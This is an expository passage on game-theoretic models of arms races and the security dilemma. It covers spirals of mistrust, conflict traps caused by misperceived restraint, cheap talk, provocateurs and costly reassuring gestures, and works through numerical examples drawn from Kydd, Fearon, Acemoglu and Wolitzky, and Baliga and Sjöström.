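Even with intelligence this poor, most races in the example involve an aggressor. Both states are security seekers in about 35% of the pairs where both build. If estimates were wrong only 10% of the time, that share would be less than 5%. Kydd's 2005 book similarly concludes that tragic spirals between security seekers are probably a small share of conflicts, and a smaller one as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky quote this conclusion but find that it need not hold when states meet repeatedly and sometimes misread each other's actions.

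### When a peaceful state can refrain

Kydd also looks for conditions under which fearful security seekers refrain from building too. If they do, only aggressive states build, and every security seeker can show that it is one. He finds that weak states, and states for which an arms race and a war would be expensive, are especially likely to refrain in order to signal peaceful aims. It is easy to see why states facing high expenses would refrain, since they have the most to gain from calming a rival. Restraint by weak states is more surprising, because they have the most to fear from an aggressor, but building would presumably do little to save them.

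Restraint can reassure a rival only if an aggressor would not copy it. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) makes a related point about reassuring signals in general: aggressors copy a signal that requires too little sacrifice, and nobody sends one that requires too much.

In *Arms Races and War*, Balsgaard (2016) studies two states that repeatedly decide whether to acquire nuclear weapons. Even an aggressor, which would like to be the only one armed, may hold off for fear of setting off a race. This makes peace easier to keep, but it also makes restraint weaker evidence of peaceful aims. Balsgaard finds that cooperation becomes less likely if pacifist states, which never arm, are more common, because aggressors then have less reason to expect a response.

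Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, gives an exact condition for peaceful states to refrain. In his model weapons accumulate, and each state can attack after seeing what the other has built. Suppose that both states start with one unit of arms and are equally mistrustful. An aggressive state builds a second unit, and attacks if its rival has not done the same. If both have two units, neither attacks. A security seeker builds when

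q > c(1 − δ) / (δvw)

where c is the cost of a unit, v is the state's income in each period and w is the chance that a state with two units defeats a state with one. The remaining symbol, δ, is the weight a state gives to the next period relative to the present one, and lies between 0 and 1. The state is comparing the cost of one more unit, spread over time, with the risk of being conquered because it did not build.

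Suppose that a unit costs 30% of one period's income and that a state with two units beats a state with one two-thirds of the time. If δ is 0.8, security seekers build when q is above about 0.11. At a q of 0.1 they don't build, so a build-up proves that a state is aggressive. If δ is 0.9, security seekers build when q is above 0.05, so at the same q of 0.1 every state builds and rivals learn nothing from a build-up.

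Fearon concludes that better monitoring can make security seekers more inclined to build. If states can detect a build-up sooner, each period in the model is shorter, which brings δ closer to 1 and makes a round of building cost less relative to what is at stake. Security seekers who build as a precaution then become harder to tell apart from aggressors.

States are not necessarily safer when they can tell aggressive states from security seekers. If only aggressive states build arms, a security seeker that refrained learns that its rival is aggressive and is then attacked. If both kinds of state build, they waste money and remain as suspicious as before, but there is no war.

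Fearon finds that suspicion rises when one state is thought much more likely than the other to be aggressive. Both may then build up arms, and both are right to become more mistrustful. This mistrust has no further consequences in his model, because two equally armed states do not attack each other. Unlike Kydd, he gives no advantage to the side that strikes first. Growing mistrust is much more dangerous when each side also fears a surprise attack.

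### Fear without hostile aims

Kydd's model supports the more general argument that two rational states can come to fear each other even when neither has hostile aims.

The argument assumes that governments cannot directly observe each other's intentions. Because some states are aggressive, a peaceful state cannot be sure that its rival is peaceful. This uncertainty can arise even if neither state is aggressive, as long as q, the probability that the rival is aggressive, is above zero. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's version of the game, it makes no difference whether q is the true probability or just what the other side believes, for whatever reason.

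The argument also assumes that peaceful states build arms less often than aggressive ones, because they need weapons only for protection, but that they sometimes build because being caught unprepared is dangerous. If this is right, a rational state must become more suspicious when it sees its rival build.

The last premise, that suspicion rises far enough to change what the state does, is the easiest to doubt because it depends on the numbers. If half of all peaceful states would also have built up their arms, a build-up raises mistrust only from 0.1 to 0.18, and the observer can still hold back. The political scientist John Mearsheimer, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky summarise him, argues that rational great powers that want to survive and can never be certain of each other's intentions will fear one another and seek as much power as they can. In these models, uncertainty alone is not enough,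 and mistrust also has to pass the threshold.

The psychological errors Jervis described may still cause or worsen many spirals, but correcting the errors would not rule out an arms race.

A rival has to infer a government's aims from incomplete evidence, even when the government itself knows they are peaceful. A government that assumes its peaceful aims are obvious makes the problem worse, because it will repeat Acheson's mistake over NATO and treat any build-up by the rival as proof of aggression.

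A state can use its knowledge of its own aims to judge how its rival is likely to see it. In the example, an aggressive state would expect 70% of peaceful rivals to have received an alarming estimate, because that estimate would be accurate. It could explain a rival's build-up as a reasonable response to its own aims, so its mistrust would rise only from 0.1 to 0.14. A peaceful state expects 30% of peaceful rivals to be alarmed, so its mistrust rises to 0.27. Peaceful states therefore have more reason than aggressive ones to be suspicious of a build-up, because they know they have given less cause for it.

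Another version of the objection is that a peaceful state should treat itself as a sample and conclude that other states are probably peaceful too. Kydd assumes that the two states' aims are unrelated, so neither can learn about the other by looking at itself. If their aims were related, perhaps because both governments faced similar pressures, a peaceful state should begin with a lower q. That would help, but it might not be enough to prevent a build-up. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, states can be certain that each other's aims are peaceful and still arm because they are unsure what the other believes.

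A state should discount a build-up it provoked itself, and Bayes' rule already allows for this. Suppose the state built first, and 80% of peaceful rivals would have responded by building. Then b is 0.8 and mistrust rises only to 0.12. If every peaceful rival would have responded, mistrust does not rise at all.

However, even a peaceful rival may be dangerous once provoked, because it is now more afraid. If mistrust is 0.12 and one in ten peaceful rivals is frightened enough to arm again, the total chance of facing an armed rival is about 0.21, just over the threshold. So a state can be right that it provoked its rival's build-up and still have to respond to it.

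The state also has to know that it provoked the rival, which it will not if the rival mistook its restraint for arming.

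## What happens when peaceful moves are misread again and again

A rival that mistakes restraint for arming will probably arm in reply, and the state that held back may not know why. Acemoglu and Wolitzky study this problem with a game in which one state moves first and the other responds to what it thinks it saw.

State A either arms or holds back, and state B observes A's move before making its own. B always recognises arming, but if A holds back, B mistakes this for arming with probability e. The payoffs depend on what each state actually did. An aggressive state arms whether it moves first or second.

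B can misread A even when B's intelligence service makes no mistake. One of A's junior commanders, or an ally, may act more aggressively than A's leaders wanted, so that B sees a real event but draws the wrong conclusion about A's policy. Acemoglu and Wolitzky speculate that errors are more likely in covert and cyber operations, and between countries with little shared history. They admit that researchers know less about the size of e than about the sources of mistrust.

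### Moving in turn

Suppose that B, if it is peaceful, copies whatever it sees. If A arms, B arms too, and A gets 0. If A holds back, it gets 1 provided that B is peaceful and also reads the move correctly, which has probability (1 − q)(1 − e). Otherwise B arms and A gets −l. Holding back is at least as good as arming when

(1 − q)(1 − e) ≥ l / (1 + l)

which rearranges to

q ≤ 1 − l / ((1 + l)(1 − e))

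In the running example, with l at 2 and e at 0.05, the threshold is about 0.30, up from 0.20 when the two states chose at the same time.

The reward for arming alone, g, does not appear in the formula because a first mover cannot arm alone. At a mistrust of 0.25, a peaceful state did better by arming when both chose at the same time, but only because the other state might have held back. If A moves first, holding back is worth about 0.14 to it and arming is worth nothing.

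Moving in turn also removes the armed equilibrium when mistrust is low. That equilibrium existed in the simultaneous game because neither state could change what the other expected, but here A can by moving first. An aggressive state never holds back, so if B sees restraint, it knows that A is peaceful, and its best reply is to hold back too. A peaceful A with a mistrust below 0.30 will therefore hold back, even if B had expected it to arm.

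The more likely B is to misread restraint, the less A gains from going first. If the two states are equally mistrustful, moving in turn makes peace easier only if e is below g/(1 + l), about 0.17 in the example.

B must judge whether a state that appears to arm is aggressive. Suppose q, the share of first movers that are aggressive, is 0.1, and e, the chance that B mistakes restraint for arming, is 0.05. Of 1,000 possible first movers, 100 are aggressive and arm. The other 900 hold back, but 45 of them appear to arm. When B sees apparent arming, its mistrust therefore rises from 0.1 to 100/145, or 0.69, and it arms. If e is 0.01, only 9 of the peaceful states appear to arm, and B's mistrust rises to 0.92. Rarer errors do more damage when they happen, because B has less reason to suspect one.

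Moderately bad observation can be worse than very bad observation. With q at 0.1, A is willing to hold back if e is below about 0.26. Between 0.26 and 0.44, both arm, because A is too worried that B will misread it and B still takes apparent arming seriously. Above 0.44, B trusts what it sees so little that it may hold back whatever it sees, and peace becomes possible again. Acemoglu and Wolitzky credit this effect to Fearon. It is a poor reason to make observation worse, since the equilibrium in which both arm also exists at that level of error.

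### Errors that both sides can see

If two peaceful states with a mistrust of 0.1 play the game once and e is 0.05, the chance of conflict is 5%. Acemoglu and Wolitzky then let the same two states play repeatedly, with A moving first in odd rounds and B in even ones. Each state keeps its type, errors are independent, and each state cares only about its payoff in the current round.

Suppose both states are peaceful, but B misreads A's restraint in the first round, leaving B's mistrust at 0.69. B moves first in the second round and arms, because 0.69 is well above 0.30. What happens next depends on whether A knows about the error.

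If A knows that it has been misread, it knows that even a peaceful B would now arm. It therefore learns nothing about B's type from seeing B arm, and its mistrust stays at 0.1. In the third round A holds back again out of self-interest, because holding back is still worth about 0.57 to it in that round and arming is worth nothing. B has a 95% chance of reading this move correctly, and the chance that it misreads three such moves in a row is one in 8,000. Once B has read one correctly, it knows for certain that A is peaceful, and it holds back whenever it moves first until A has seen it do so.

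Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that in this version two peaceful states always reach lasting peace. An aggressor also cannot exploit A's patience for long. When A knows that B has read its restraint correctly, A expects a peaceful B to hold back in the next round. If B appears to arm instead, A's mistrust jumps to 0.69.

### Errors that only one side knows about

States seldom know how a rival has interpreted their actions. They cannot easily tell whether the rival regards their military budget as normal or provocative, or whether it blames a border skirmish on a rash lieutenant or on a change of strategy.

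If A does not know about B's error, B appears to arm in the second round for no reason. B may be aggressive, B may have misread A in the first round, or A may be misreading B now. Of 1,000 possible rivals, 100 are aggressive. Of the 900 peaceful ones, 45 would have misread A, and A would misread about 43 of the rest. About 188 rivals would therefore appear to arm, and 100 of them are aggressive, so A's mistrust rises to 100/188, or 0.53. That is above the threshold, so A arms in the third round, and B arms in the fourth.

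| Round | A knows that B misread it | A does not know |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A holds back, B sees arming | A holds back, B sees arming |
| 2 | B arms, A's mistrust stays at 0.10 | B arms, A's mistrust rises to 0.53 |
| 3 | A holds back, B very probably sees it | A arms |
| 4 | B holds back | B arms |
| Later | Peace, once each has seen the other hold back | Both arm in every round |

Acemoglu and Wolitzky call the outcome in the right-hand column a conflict trap. It is permanent because both types of state would now arm, so neither state learns anything from seeing the other do so. A's mistrust stays at 0.53 and B's at 0.69. A still thinks there is almost an even chance that B is peaceful, but it could find out only by holding back, and the expected loss in the current round would be too great.

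The two sides also come to remember the conflict differently. A remembers that B armed first and without provocation, while B remembers responding to A. Acemoglu and Wolitzky quote Richard English, a historian of the Irish Republican Army, on the same pattern: "Everyone claims to be reacting appropriately to someone else's violence."

One early error can trap two peaceful states only if they were fairly suspicious to begin with. If mistrust had started at 0.01, the misread move would have raised B's mistrust to about 0.17, and B would still have held back. The timing of the error also matters. If B reads A's first move correctly, it knows from then on that A is peaceful, so it holds back whenever it moves first, and A eventually sees this. Under these rules, two peaceful states with a mistrust of 0.1 are trapped only if the first move is misread, which has probability e.

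### Short memories

In *Cycles of Conflict*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2014) earlier studied a version in which errors are private and memory is short. Each state knows only how its rival's last opening move looked. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think of a state as a succession of generations, each inheriting a friendly or hostile relationship without knowing how it came about. They concede that everyone has access to history books, but point out that people still disagree about how and when a conflict started.

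The conflict begins as before. B misreads A in the first round and arms in the second, and A then arms in the third. But a state that sees arming no longer knows how long the conflict has lasted. It knows only that a single error at any point so far would have been enough to cause it. The more rounds there have been, the more chances there were for an accident, and the less the present hostility reveals about the rival. After t rounds, a state that sees arming has a mistrust of

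q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − (1 − e)^t))

With q at 0.1 and e at 0.05, this gives the following values.

| Rounds so far | Mistrust on seeing the rival arm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.295 |

The exact threshold is 0.298, so after six rounds mistrust has just fallen below it. The state that moves first in round seven holds back, even though it last saw its rival arming. If the rival is peaceful and reads this correctly, peace returns and lasts until the next error. Otherwise, the conflict continues until the next attempt, six rounds later.

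States with full memories cannot end a conflict by reasoning that it probably began by accident, because they remember that it began almost immediately, when there had been only two opportunities for an accident. Uncertainty about how a conflict started therefore helps to prolong it for a while, but eventually ends it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer this mechanism to explain why Colombia's civil wars kept stopping and restarting, though they say that establishing that it operates in practice would take serious empirical work.

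If e falls to 0.01, the states try again for peace only once every 26 rounds. Conflicts start less often but last longer, and the two effects nearly cancel out.

| Chance of error | Rounds between fresh attempts | Share of rounds in which a peaceful pair is in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 16% |
| 1% | 26 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 253 | 12% |

Making errors fifty times rarer cuts the time in conflict by only about a quarter. By Acemoglu and Wolitzky's formula, the share of time in conflict never falls below about 11.6% in this example unless errors stop altogether.

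### Are tragic spirals rare?

Acemoglu and Wolitzky agree with Kydd that in games played once, tragic spirals between security seekers are rare, and become rarer as information improves. But on repeated games, their view is closer to that of Mearsheimer and Kenneth Waltz, who both expected such conflicts to be common.

The running example shows how much of the dispute depends on memory. If each state has a 10% chance of being aggressive, both are peaceful in 81% of pairs. In the other 19%, at least one state arms in every round. The table gives the share of all long-run conflict that occurs between two peaceful states when errors are private.

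| Chance of error | Full memory | Memory of one round |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 41% |
| 1% | 4% | 35% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 33% |

If states remember every earlier round, Kydd is right that tragic conflicts are a minority, and they almost disappear as errors become rarer, although each one is permanent (the conflict trap). If states remember only the last round, tragic conflicts remain about a third of all conflict even as errors become rarer (the conflict cycle). The trap is more alarming, but it is the cycle that contradicts Kydd, and it occurs only when states forget earlier rounds.

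No great power remembers only its rival's last move. In *Cycles of Conflict*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that states keep making new attempts at peace however many past moves they remember, provided the number is fixed, and even if they also remember some older grievances. But they do not work out how much time the states would then spend in conflict, because the calculation becomes too difficult. So their answer to Kydd is convincing for states with very short memories but unproven for states with long ones. Institutions do forget some things, since new leaders may distrust their predecessors' account of a quarrel, but they still remember much more than one move.

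The regular timetable matters much less. If states do not know how many rounds have passed, they try for peace at random instead. With e at 0.05, a peaceful state that has just seen its rival arm refrains from arming about 15% of the time when it next moves first. Pairs of peaceful states are then in conflict in about 26% of rounds, or about 23% if e is 0.01.

The assumption that arming is never mistaken for restraint also matters less for the cycles, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky find are essentially unchanged when each can be mistaken for the other. It matters more for the full-memory results, where a single correctly read act of restraint permanently proves that a state is peaceful. If an aggressor's build-up could pass for restraint, such an act would be weaker evidence, and a lasting peace would presumably take longer to establish. In a related model where only one side is unsure of the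 other, Dominic Rohner and colleagues allow both kinds of error and also find that permanent war is possible.

The trap's permanence depends heavily on the states being short-sighted. With its mistrust at 0.53, A loses about 0.67 on average by holding back for one round. But there is a 44% chance that B is peaceful and reads the move correctly, and then both could have peace from the next round on. If that peace lasted, the attempt would be worthwhile for any state that valued the next round at more than about 60% of the present one. This figure is rough because it takes B's behaviour as given, but most governments probably look further ahead than that. Acemoglu and Wolitzky themselves suggest that a more far-sighted leader could break a trap, as could one whose gestures are hard to misread, and give Nelson Mandela as an example.

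Restraint is harder to interpret when states are far-sighted, because in Balsgaard's model even aggressors may hold back for fear of an arms race. This problem does not arise in the short-sighted model, where aggressors never pretend to be peaceful.

Kydd also argued that states' beliefs are more likely to settle on the truth than on an error. If states have short memories, their beliefs never settle. Even with perfect memories, beliefs may not settle if states sometimes change type, perhaps because a new government takes over. What a rival proved about itself ten years ago may then no longer be true.

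Part of the disagreement is over what it means for information to improve. In Kydd's model, states get better estimates of what their rivals want, while in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's they get better at seeing what their rivals do, which leaves the initial mistrust unchanged. In the short-memory example, lowering that mistrust from 0.1 to 0.05 would reduce the minimum share of time in conflict from about 12% to about 5%, and lowering it to 0.01 would reduce it to about 1%. Conflict disappears only if mistrust and errors both become very rare. Better knowledge of a rival's preferences does not reliably prevent war either. In a separate bargaining model by Balsgaard and Thomas Jensen, one state makes a demand without knowing how willing the other is to fight, and more accurate information about that willingness sometimes makes war more likely.

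All these versions also assume that states know how often they make mistakes. If B thinks its error rate is 0.01 when it is really 0.05, a misread move will raise its mistrust to 0.92 instead of the justified 0.69. An intelligence service that is overconfident in its own reports could make a conflict harder to end.

The surest way out of a trap would be for A to learn what B thought it saw in the first round. Both states would then know about the misperception and, if both were peaceful, could recover. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think that helping countries recognise each other's misperceptions may be among the most important things international organisations do. But B would have to tell A that it had armed only in response to an apparent threat, and an aggressive B would have good reason to say the same.

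## Whether talks alone can stop an arms race

Two peaceful states could escape a conflict trap if one could explain why it had armed and the other could believe the explanation. Governments talk to their rivals, but much of what they say is cheap talk, meaning messages that a government can send without giving anything up and that bind nobody. Baliga and Sjöström also count arms control treaties as cheap talk, because there is no world court to enforce them.

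### Why every state claims to be peaceful

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that an agreement on the peaceful outcome "conveys no information about what the players will do". Rescaled to the standard payoffs, his example is a stag hunt where g is 0.5 and l is 3.5. A does better if B holds back, whether A plans to arm (0.5 instead of 0) or to hold back (1 instead of −3.5). A will therefore promise restraint whatever it plans to do.

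Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give a more general test. A claim is credible if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. A job applicant who would hate work beyond her ability can be trusted to describe her ability honestly, but one who wants the better-paid job regardless of her ability cannot. Aumann's state is like the second applicant.

Even so, Farrell and Rabin suspected that people playing Aumann's game would reach the good outcome by talking. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this with students in Barcelona. One player in each pair sent a note stating an intended move, and then both chose. Across three versions of the game, pairs reached the cooperative outcome 86% of the time, compared with 13% to 21% when nobody could send a note. In a prisoner's dilemma, most senders also promised to cooperate, but only about one in ten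 of them did.

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing*, got results closer to Aumann's view. Both players sent messages, and they announced the cooperative action 81% of the time but took it 42% of the time, up from 19% without messages. A player had to be seven-eighths sure that the other would cooperate for cooperating to be worth the risk. The same was true in the riskiest of Charness's games, so the level of risk does not explain why the two studies' results differ. They may differ partly because Charness let only one player send messages.

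All these players knew each other's payoffs. A government also has to worry that the promise comes from an aggressive state, which would arm even if it believed the promises it received in return.

### Who says dove and who says hawk

Baliga and Sjöström include this worry in a model where each state's cost of arming, *c*, is private. A state gains *a* by arming alone and loses *d* if only its rival arms. When the multiplier condition holds, both states arm. Baliga and Sjöström then let the states simultaneously say "dove" or "hawk" before choosing whether to arm.

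Talks cannot rely on peaceful states to say dove and tough ones to say hawk. Saying hawk would frighten the rival into arming, so a tough state would do better to say dove as well. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if a single level of the cost of arming separates the states that say dove from those that say hawk, both sides will arm whatever they say.

Their solution divides states into three groups by cost. States with the lowest costs are "very tough", and include all the aggressive ones. States with slightly higher costs are "fairly tough", and the rest are "normal". Very tough and normal states say "dove", while fairly tough states say "hawk".

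| Messages | What the states do next |
|---|---|
| Both say dove | Normal states hold back, very tough states arm |
| Both say hawk | Both hold back |
| One says each | Both arm |

Two states that both say "hawk" can hold back from arming, because only fairly tough states say it, and each of them is happy to hold back if its rival does.

Suppose that costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, that d is 1.5 and that a is 0.001. Without talk, this is the case in which one aggressive state in a thousand was enough to make everyone arm after sixteen rounds of reasoning. Call the cost that separates very tough from fairly tough states L, and the cost that separates fairly tough from normal states H. They have to satisfy

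(H − L)L = (1 − H)a

(1 − 2(H − L))H = Ld

In the first equation, a state with cost L does equally well by saying hawk and by saying dove and then arming. In the second, a state with cost H does equally well by saying hawk and by being a sincere dove, which holds back if its rival also says dove. The solution is L of about 0.040 and H of about 0.064, so 4.0% of states are very tough, 2.3% are fairly tough and 93.6% are normal.

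An example state from each group shows why none wants to switch. Mutual restraint is worth 0 in this model, so the expected payoffs are all losses.

| State's cost | Say dove, then arm | Say hawk | Say dove and mean it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (very tough) | **−0.0191** | −0.0195 | −0.0611 |
| 0.05 (fairly tough) | −0.0491 | **−0.0488** | −0.0618 |
| 0.50 (normal) | −0.4991 | −0.4884 | **−0.0722** |

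A very tough state intends to arm anyway and mainly wants its rival not to. Saying "dove" gives it a 94% chance of facing an unarmed rival, compared with 2% if it says "hawk". A normal state finds arming expensive, and saying "hawk" would draw it into far more arms races. A fairly tough state mainly wants to match its rival's choice. If it says "hawk", it always knows what the rival will do, and it saves the cost of arming whenever the rival also says "hawk".

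### Why the fear stops spreading

After both states have said dove, each knows that the other is either normal or very tough. The chance that it is very tough, and will arm, is about 4.1%. That risk would lead any state with a cost below about 0.063 to arm. In the game without talk, many states had costs just above 0.040, and their arming frightened states with higher costs. With talk, those states have all said hawk, so neither dove can be one of them. The most fearful remaining normal state has a cost of about 0.064 and can tolerate a risk of 4.2%, so it holds back, as does every normal state with a higher cost.

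As a result, neither side arms in about 88% of cases. Talk works less well when aggressive states are more common.

| Aggressive states | Neither arms | One arms alone | Both arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 87.7% | 7.6% | 4.7% |
| 1% | 67.5% | 16.7% | 15.8% |
| 5% | 45.3% | 15.6% | 39.1% |

If more than about 5.6% of states are aggressive, an equilibrium of this kind no longer exists in the example.

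Baliga and Sjöström show that talks that prevent an otherwise certain arms race must leave some peaceful states unarmed while an aggressor arms, because an aggressor will never identify itself. Normal states accept this risk because talks reduce their expected loss, from 0.5 to about 0.07 in the earlier table.

The arrangement is delicate, though, because it depends on fairly tough states saying hawk. With a at 0.001, they never gain more than about 0.0005 by doing so, which is less than 1% of the cost of arming. If they said dove too, the gap would close and the fear would spread again. Their gain also depends entirely on the understanding that two states that both say hawk will leave each other alone, and it is hard to think of real governments that reassured each other by both sounding hostile.

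Baliga and Sjöström find governments that behaved like each group. In 1912 Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" to Germany, but Germany took a hawkish line and both countries kept building warships. In 1935 Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35% of the size of the British one, but he did not intend to respect the limit. The United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere doves when they signed the test ban treaty of 1963. These cases illustrate the model rather than test it, because Baliga and Sjöström sort the governments with hindsight.

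Even where useful talk is possible, it need not happen. If each state ignores what the other says, neither has a reason to choose its words carefully, so each is right to ignore the other. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and Farrell and Rabin point out that one always exists. In the example, it leads back to the arms race. Another informative equilibrium also exists, in which about half of all states say "hawk" and both sides refrain from arming only about half the time.

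Farrell and Rabin find babbling absurd between people who share a language and have no reason to lie. Listeners normally start from the literal meaning of a claim and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. In an arms race, a rival may want its promises believed even if it plans to keep arming, so a government that dismisses them may not be making a mistake.

### When both sides are unsure about the same thing

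Acharya and Ramsay are much more pessimistic about talk. In their model, each state has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the offence-defence balance, and without talk both states arm whatever their estimates are.

Suppose talk did help. Then there would be a lowest reading at which a state holds back after hearing the right message. A rival with a slightly lower reading will arm, but it would still like to be the only one armed, so it sends the same message. A state at this lowest reading cannot tell that rival from a sincere one, and is likely enough to face it that arming is the better choice. So no such lowest reading can exist, and no state ever holds back.

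This argument works fully in a version where readings come in whole steps, and no amount of talk helps in that version. Acharya and Ramsay have narrower results for readings that vary continuously. If only one side can speak, choosing from any finite list of messages, both still arm. If both can speak and each has two messages, as in Baliga and Sjöström's model, Acharya and Ramsay's proof that both still arm applies only when a peaceful state's threshold of mistrust is below one-eighth. The running example has a threshold of 0.20, so only the one-speaker proof covers it. Acharya and Ramsay say that the one-eighth limit may be stricter than necessary, and they leave open whether some richer conversation could succeed.

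The close relation between the two states' readings cannot fully explain why talk fails in this model, even though the costs in the other model are independent. Acharya and Ramsay cite an example by Baliga and Stephen Morris in which the states' types are related and talk still helps, even when only one side speaks.

The effect of talks depends more on whether a state's private knowledge changes what it wants from them. When costs are private, some states mainly want an unarmed rival and others mainly want to match whatever the rival does, which gives the fairly tough states a reason to send a hawkish message. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, two states that are both sure they are in a stag hunt have the same kind of stake in the outcome, even if their readings differ. They differ only in what they expect the other to do, and both want to sound reassuring.

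So talks have a better chance when governments are unsure of each other's aims than when they are both unsure whether a new weapon favours the attacker. The years before 1914 fit either description. Baliga and Sjöström argue that Churchill's proposal failed because Germany answered as a hawk. Acharya and Ramsay think their model suits the period, and if it does, a friendlier German answer might have made no difference.

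Both models keep Aumann's assumption that a state that arms would prefer its rival not to. Acharya and Ramsay give an example in which talk succeeds once they drop this assumption, but they consider the preferences in that example implausible.

### Messages from people who want a conflict

Hostile words can be more informative than friendly ones. In the three-group equilibrium, only a fairly tough state says "hawk", while a state that says "dove" could be sincere or lying. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) also finds that statements alone can change how adversaries see each other's intentions. In its model, a threatened state has more options than backing down or standing firm. If words can change what a rival does, third parties may want to use them too.

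*The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) adds a third party that knows how A's leader feels about arming and can send a public message. If the third party is a provocateur, it wants A to arm and B to hold back. Everyone knows this, so it may seem that nobody should listen to the message.

However, the provocateur wants to send a hostile message only when A's leader would normally hold back but would arm out of fear of B. If the leader will arm anyway, or will hold back regardless, a provocation only makes B more likely to arm, which the provocateur does not want. B can therefore infer from a provocation that A's leader is of this nervous kind and is about to arm. B arms in response, unless it is so averse to arming that it never would, and A arms because it expects B to.

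A lack of provocation also does harm, because it makes B slightly more willing to arm. B can infer that A's leader is not one of the nervous ones, who would all have held back if left alone. The remaining leaders are more likely on average to arm.

Suppose costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a is 0.1 and d is 0.5, so that half of all states never arm. Without a provocateur, neither side arms 69% of the time, and both arm about 3% of the time. With a provocateur, neither side arms 57% of the time, and both arm about 9% of the time. A provocation happens in only 13% of cases, but even when none occurs, B's chance of arming rises from 16.7% to 17.9%.

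All types of leader in both countries are worse off, including aggressive ones who, like the provocateur, want A to arm. A pacifist who wants both sides to hold back cannot repair the damage in this kind of game, because he would send the calming message whatever A's leader was like, so B would learn nothing from it.

Baliga and Sjöström's examples include Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which helped to start the Second Intifada, and the attack on the Indian Parliament in December 2001 by militants whom they describe as sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency, the ISI. India mobilised, and Pakistan's president moved troops to the Indian border from the Afghan border, where they had been pressuring militants. In Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace* (2012), Baliga adds that there was no terrorist activity before the Pakistani army's attack at Kargil in 1999.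 The ISI knew the army was going to fight anyway, so it had no need to provoke India.

An attack on a parliament is not cheap talk, but Baliga and Sjöström show that the result still holds if the provocateur loses something by sending a message, provided the loss is not too large. A more doubtful assumption is that the provocateur knows the leader's mind perfectly. If he is sometimes ignorant, his silence reveals less and does less harm. But peace is then more likely without a provocation, so an informed provocateur provokes more often.

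Both countries would be better off if they ignored provocateurs. This is also an equilibrium, since there is always a "babbling" equilibrium in which messages are ignored, but it is difficult to reach once the countries have started to listen. Aumann's objection applies again, because a leader would propose that both sides stay calm after an attack even if he were planning to arm. Restraint may also hurt him politically at home, because voters can take it for weakness.

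Malis (2025) offers a different account, in which a provocation can benefit the leaders of both countries, A and B. The two governments in effect collude against the opposition in A. B's first move towards conflict improves its own security and helps A's leader at home, and cheap talk between the two governments is enough to arrange it. Leaders in that position would not want to ignore a provocation.

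## Proving peaceful intentions through costly restraint

An aggressive state can promise peace as easily as a peaceful one can, but it finds weapons harder to give up because it wants to use them. A costly signal is an action that informs a rival because one type of state would lose too much by taking it. Restraint can be such a signal if the losses it brings are acceptable to a peaceful state but not to an aggressive one.

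In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and chapter 7 of his 2005 book, Kydd asked when a state can prove its peaceful intentions through costly restraint. He used a two-round game in which each state's actions in the first round can change what the other believes in the second.

### The reassurance game

In each of the two rounds, both states choose at the same time whether to arm or hold back. They see each other's first choice before making the second. The stakes of the first round are w times those of the second. A small w might represent withdrawing a few units from a border, and a large w scrapping a whole class of weapon.

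Suppose that mistrust, q, is 0.4 on both sides. Peaceful states have the standard payoffs, and aggressive states have the same payoffs except that they get 2 from arming alone. The threshold for a single round is 0.20, so peaceful states would arm if there were only one round.

Suppose peaceful states hold back in the first round and aggressive ones arm. Each state then knows the other's type, so two peaceful states can safely hold back in the second round, while all other pairs arm. This is an equilibrium only if neither type would do better by imitating the other.

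For a peaceful state, the steps are as follows.

1. In the first round, holding back is worth 0.6 × w − 0.4 × 2w, or −0.2w. Arming is worth 0.6 × 0.5w, or 0.3w. So the gesture costs it 0.5w.
2. If it made the gesture, it has a 0.6 chance of peace in the second round, which is worth 1. If it armed, its rival takes it for an aggressor and arms, and it gets 0. So the gesture gains it 0.6.
3. It makes the gesture if 0.5w is no more than 0.6, which means that w can be at most 1.2.

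For an aggressive state, both the cost and the gain are larger.

1. Holding back is again worth −0.2w, but arming is worth 0.6 × 2w, or 1.2w. So copying the gesture costs it 1.4w.
2. If it copied the gesture, it would have a 0.6 chance of arming alone against a trusting rival in the second round, which is worth 2. So copying gains it 1.2.
3. It declines to copy if 1.4w is at least 1.2, which means that w must be at least 0.86.

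| Size of gesture (w) | Peaceful state: cost and gain | Aggressive state: cost and gain | Who would make the gesture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.6 | 0.7 and 1.2 | Both types, so it proves nothing |
| 1 | 0.5 and 0.6 | 1.4 and 1.2 | Only peaceful states |
| 1.5 | 0.75 and 0.6 | 2.1 and 1.2 | Neither type |

When w is 1, the first round is the same as the game in which a peaceful state would normally arm. Here it holds back because restraint may convince the other state that it is peaceful, even though it has a 40% chance of losing 2 to an aggressor.

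Offensive realists, the school to which Mearsheimer belongs, doubt that any gesture can be both large enough to convince a rival and small enough to risk (Yoder and Haynes 2020, *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*). Kydd replied that peaceful states can always find a gesture of the right size, "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

The example only partly supports him. For any q above 0.20, the same steps show that the gesture works if

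2(1 − q) / (1 + q) ≤ w ≤ (1 − q) / (2.5q − 0.5)

| Mistrust (q) | Smallest gesture an aggressor won't copy | Largest gesture a peaceful state will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.08 | 2.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.86 | 1.20 |
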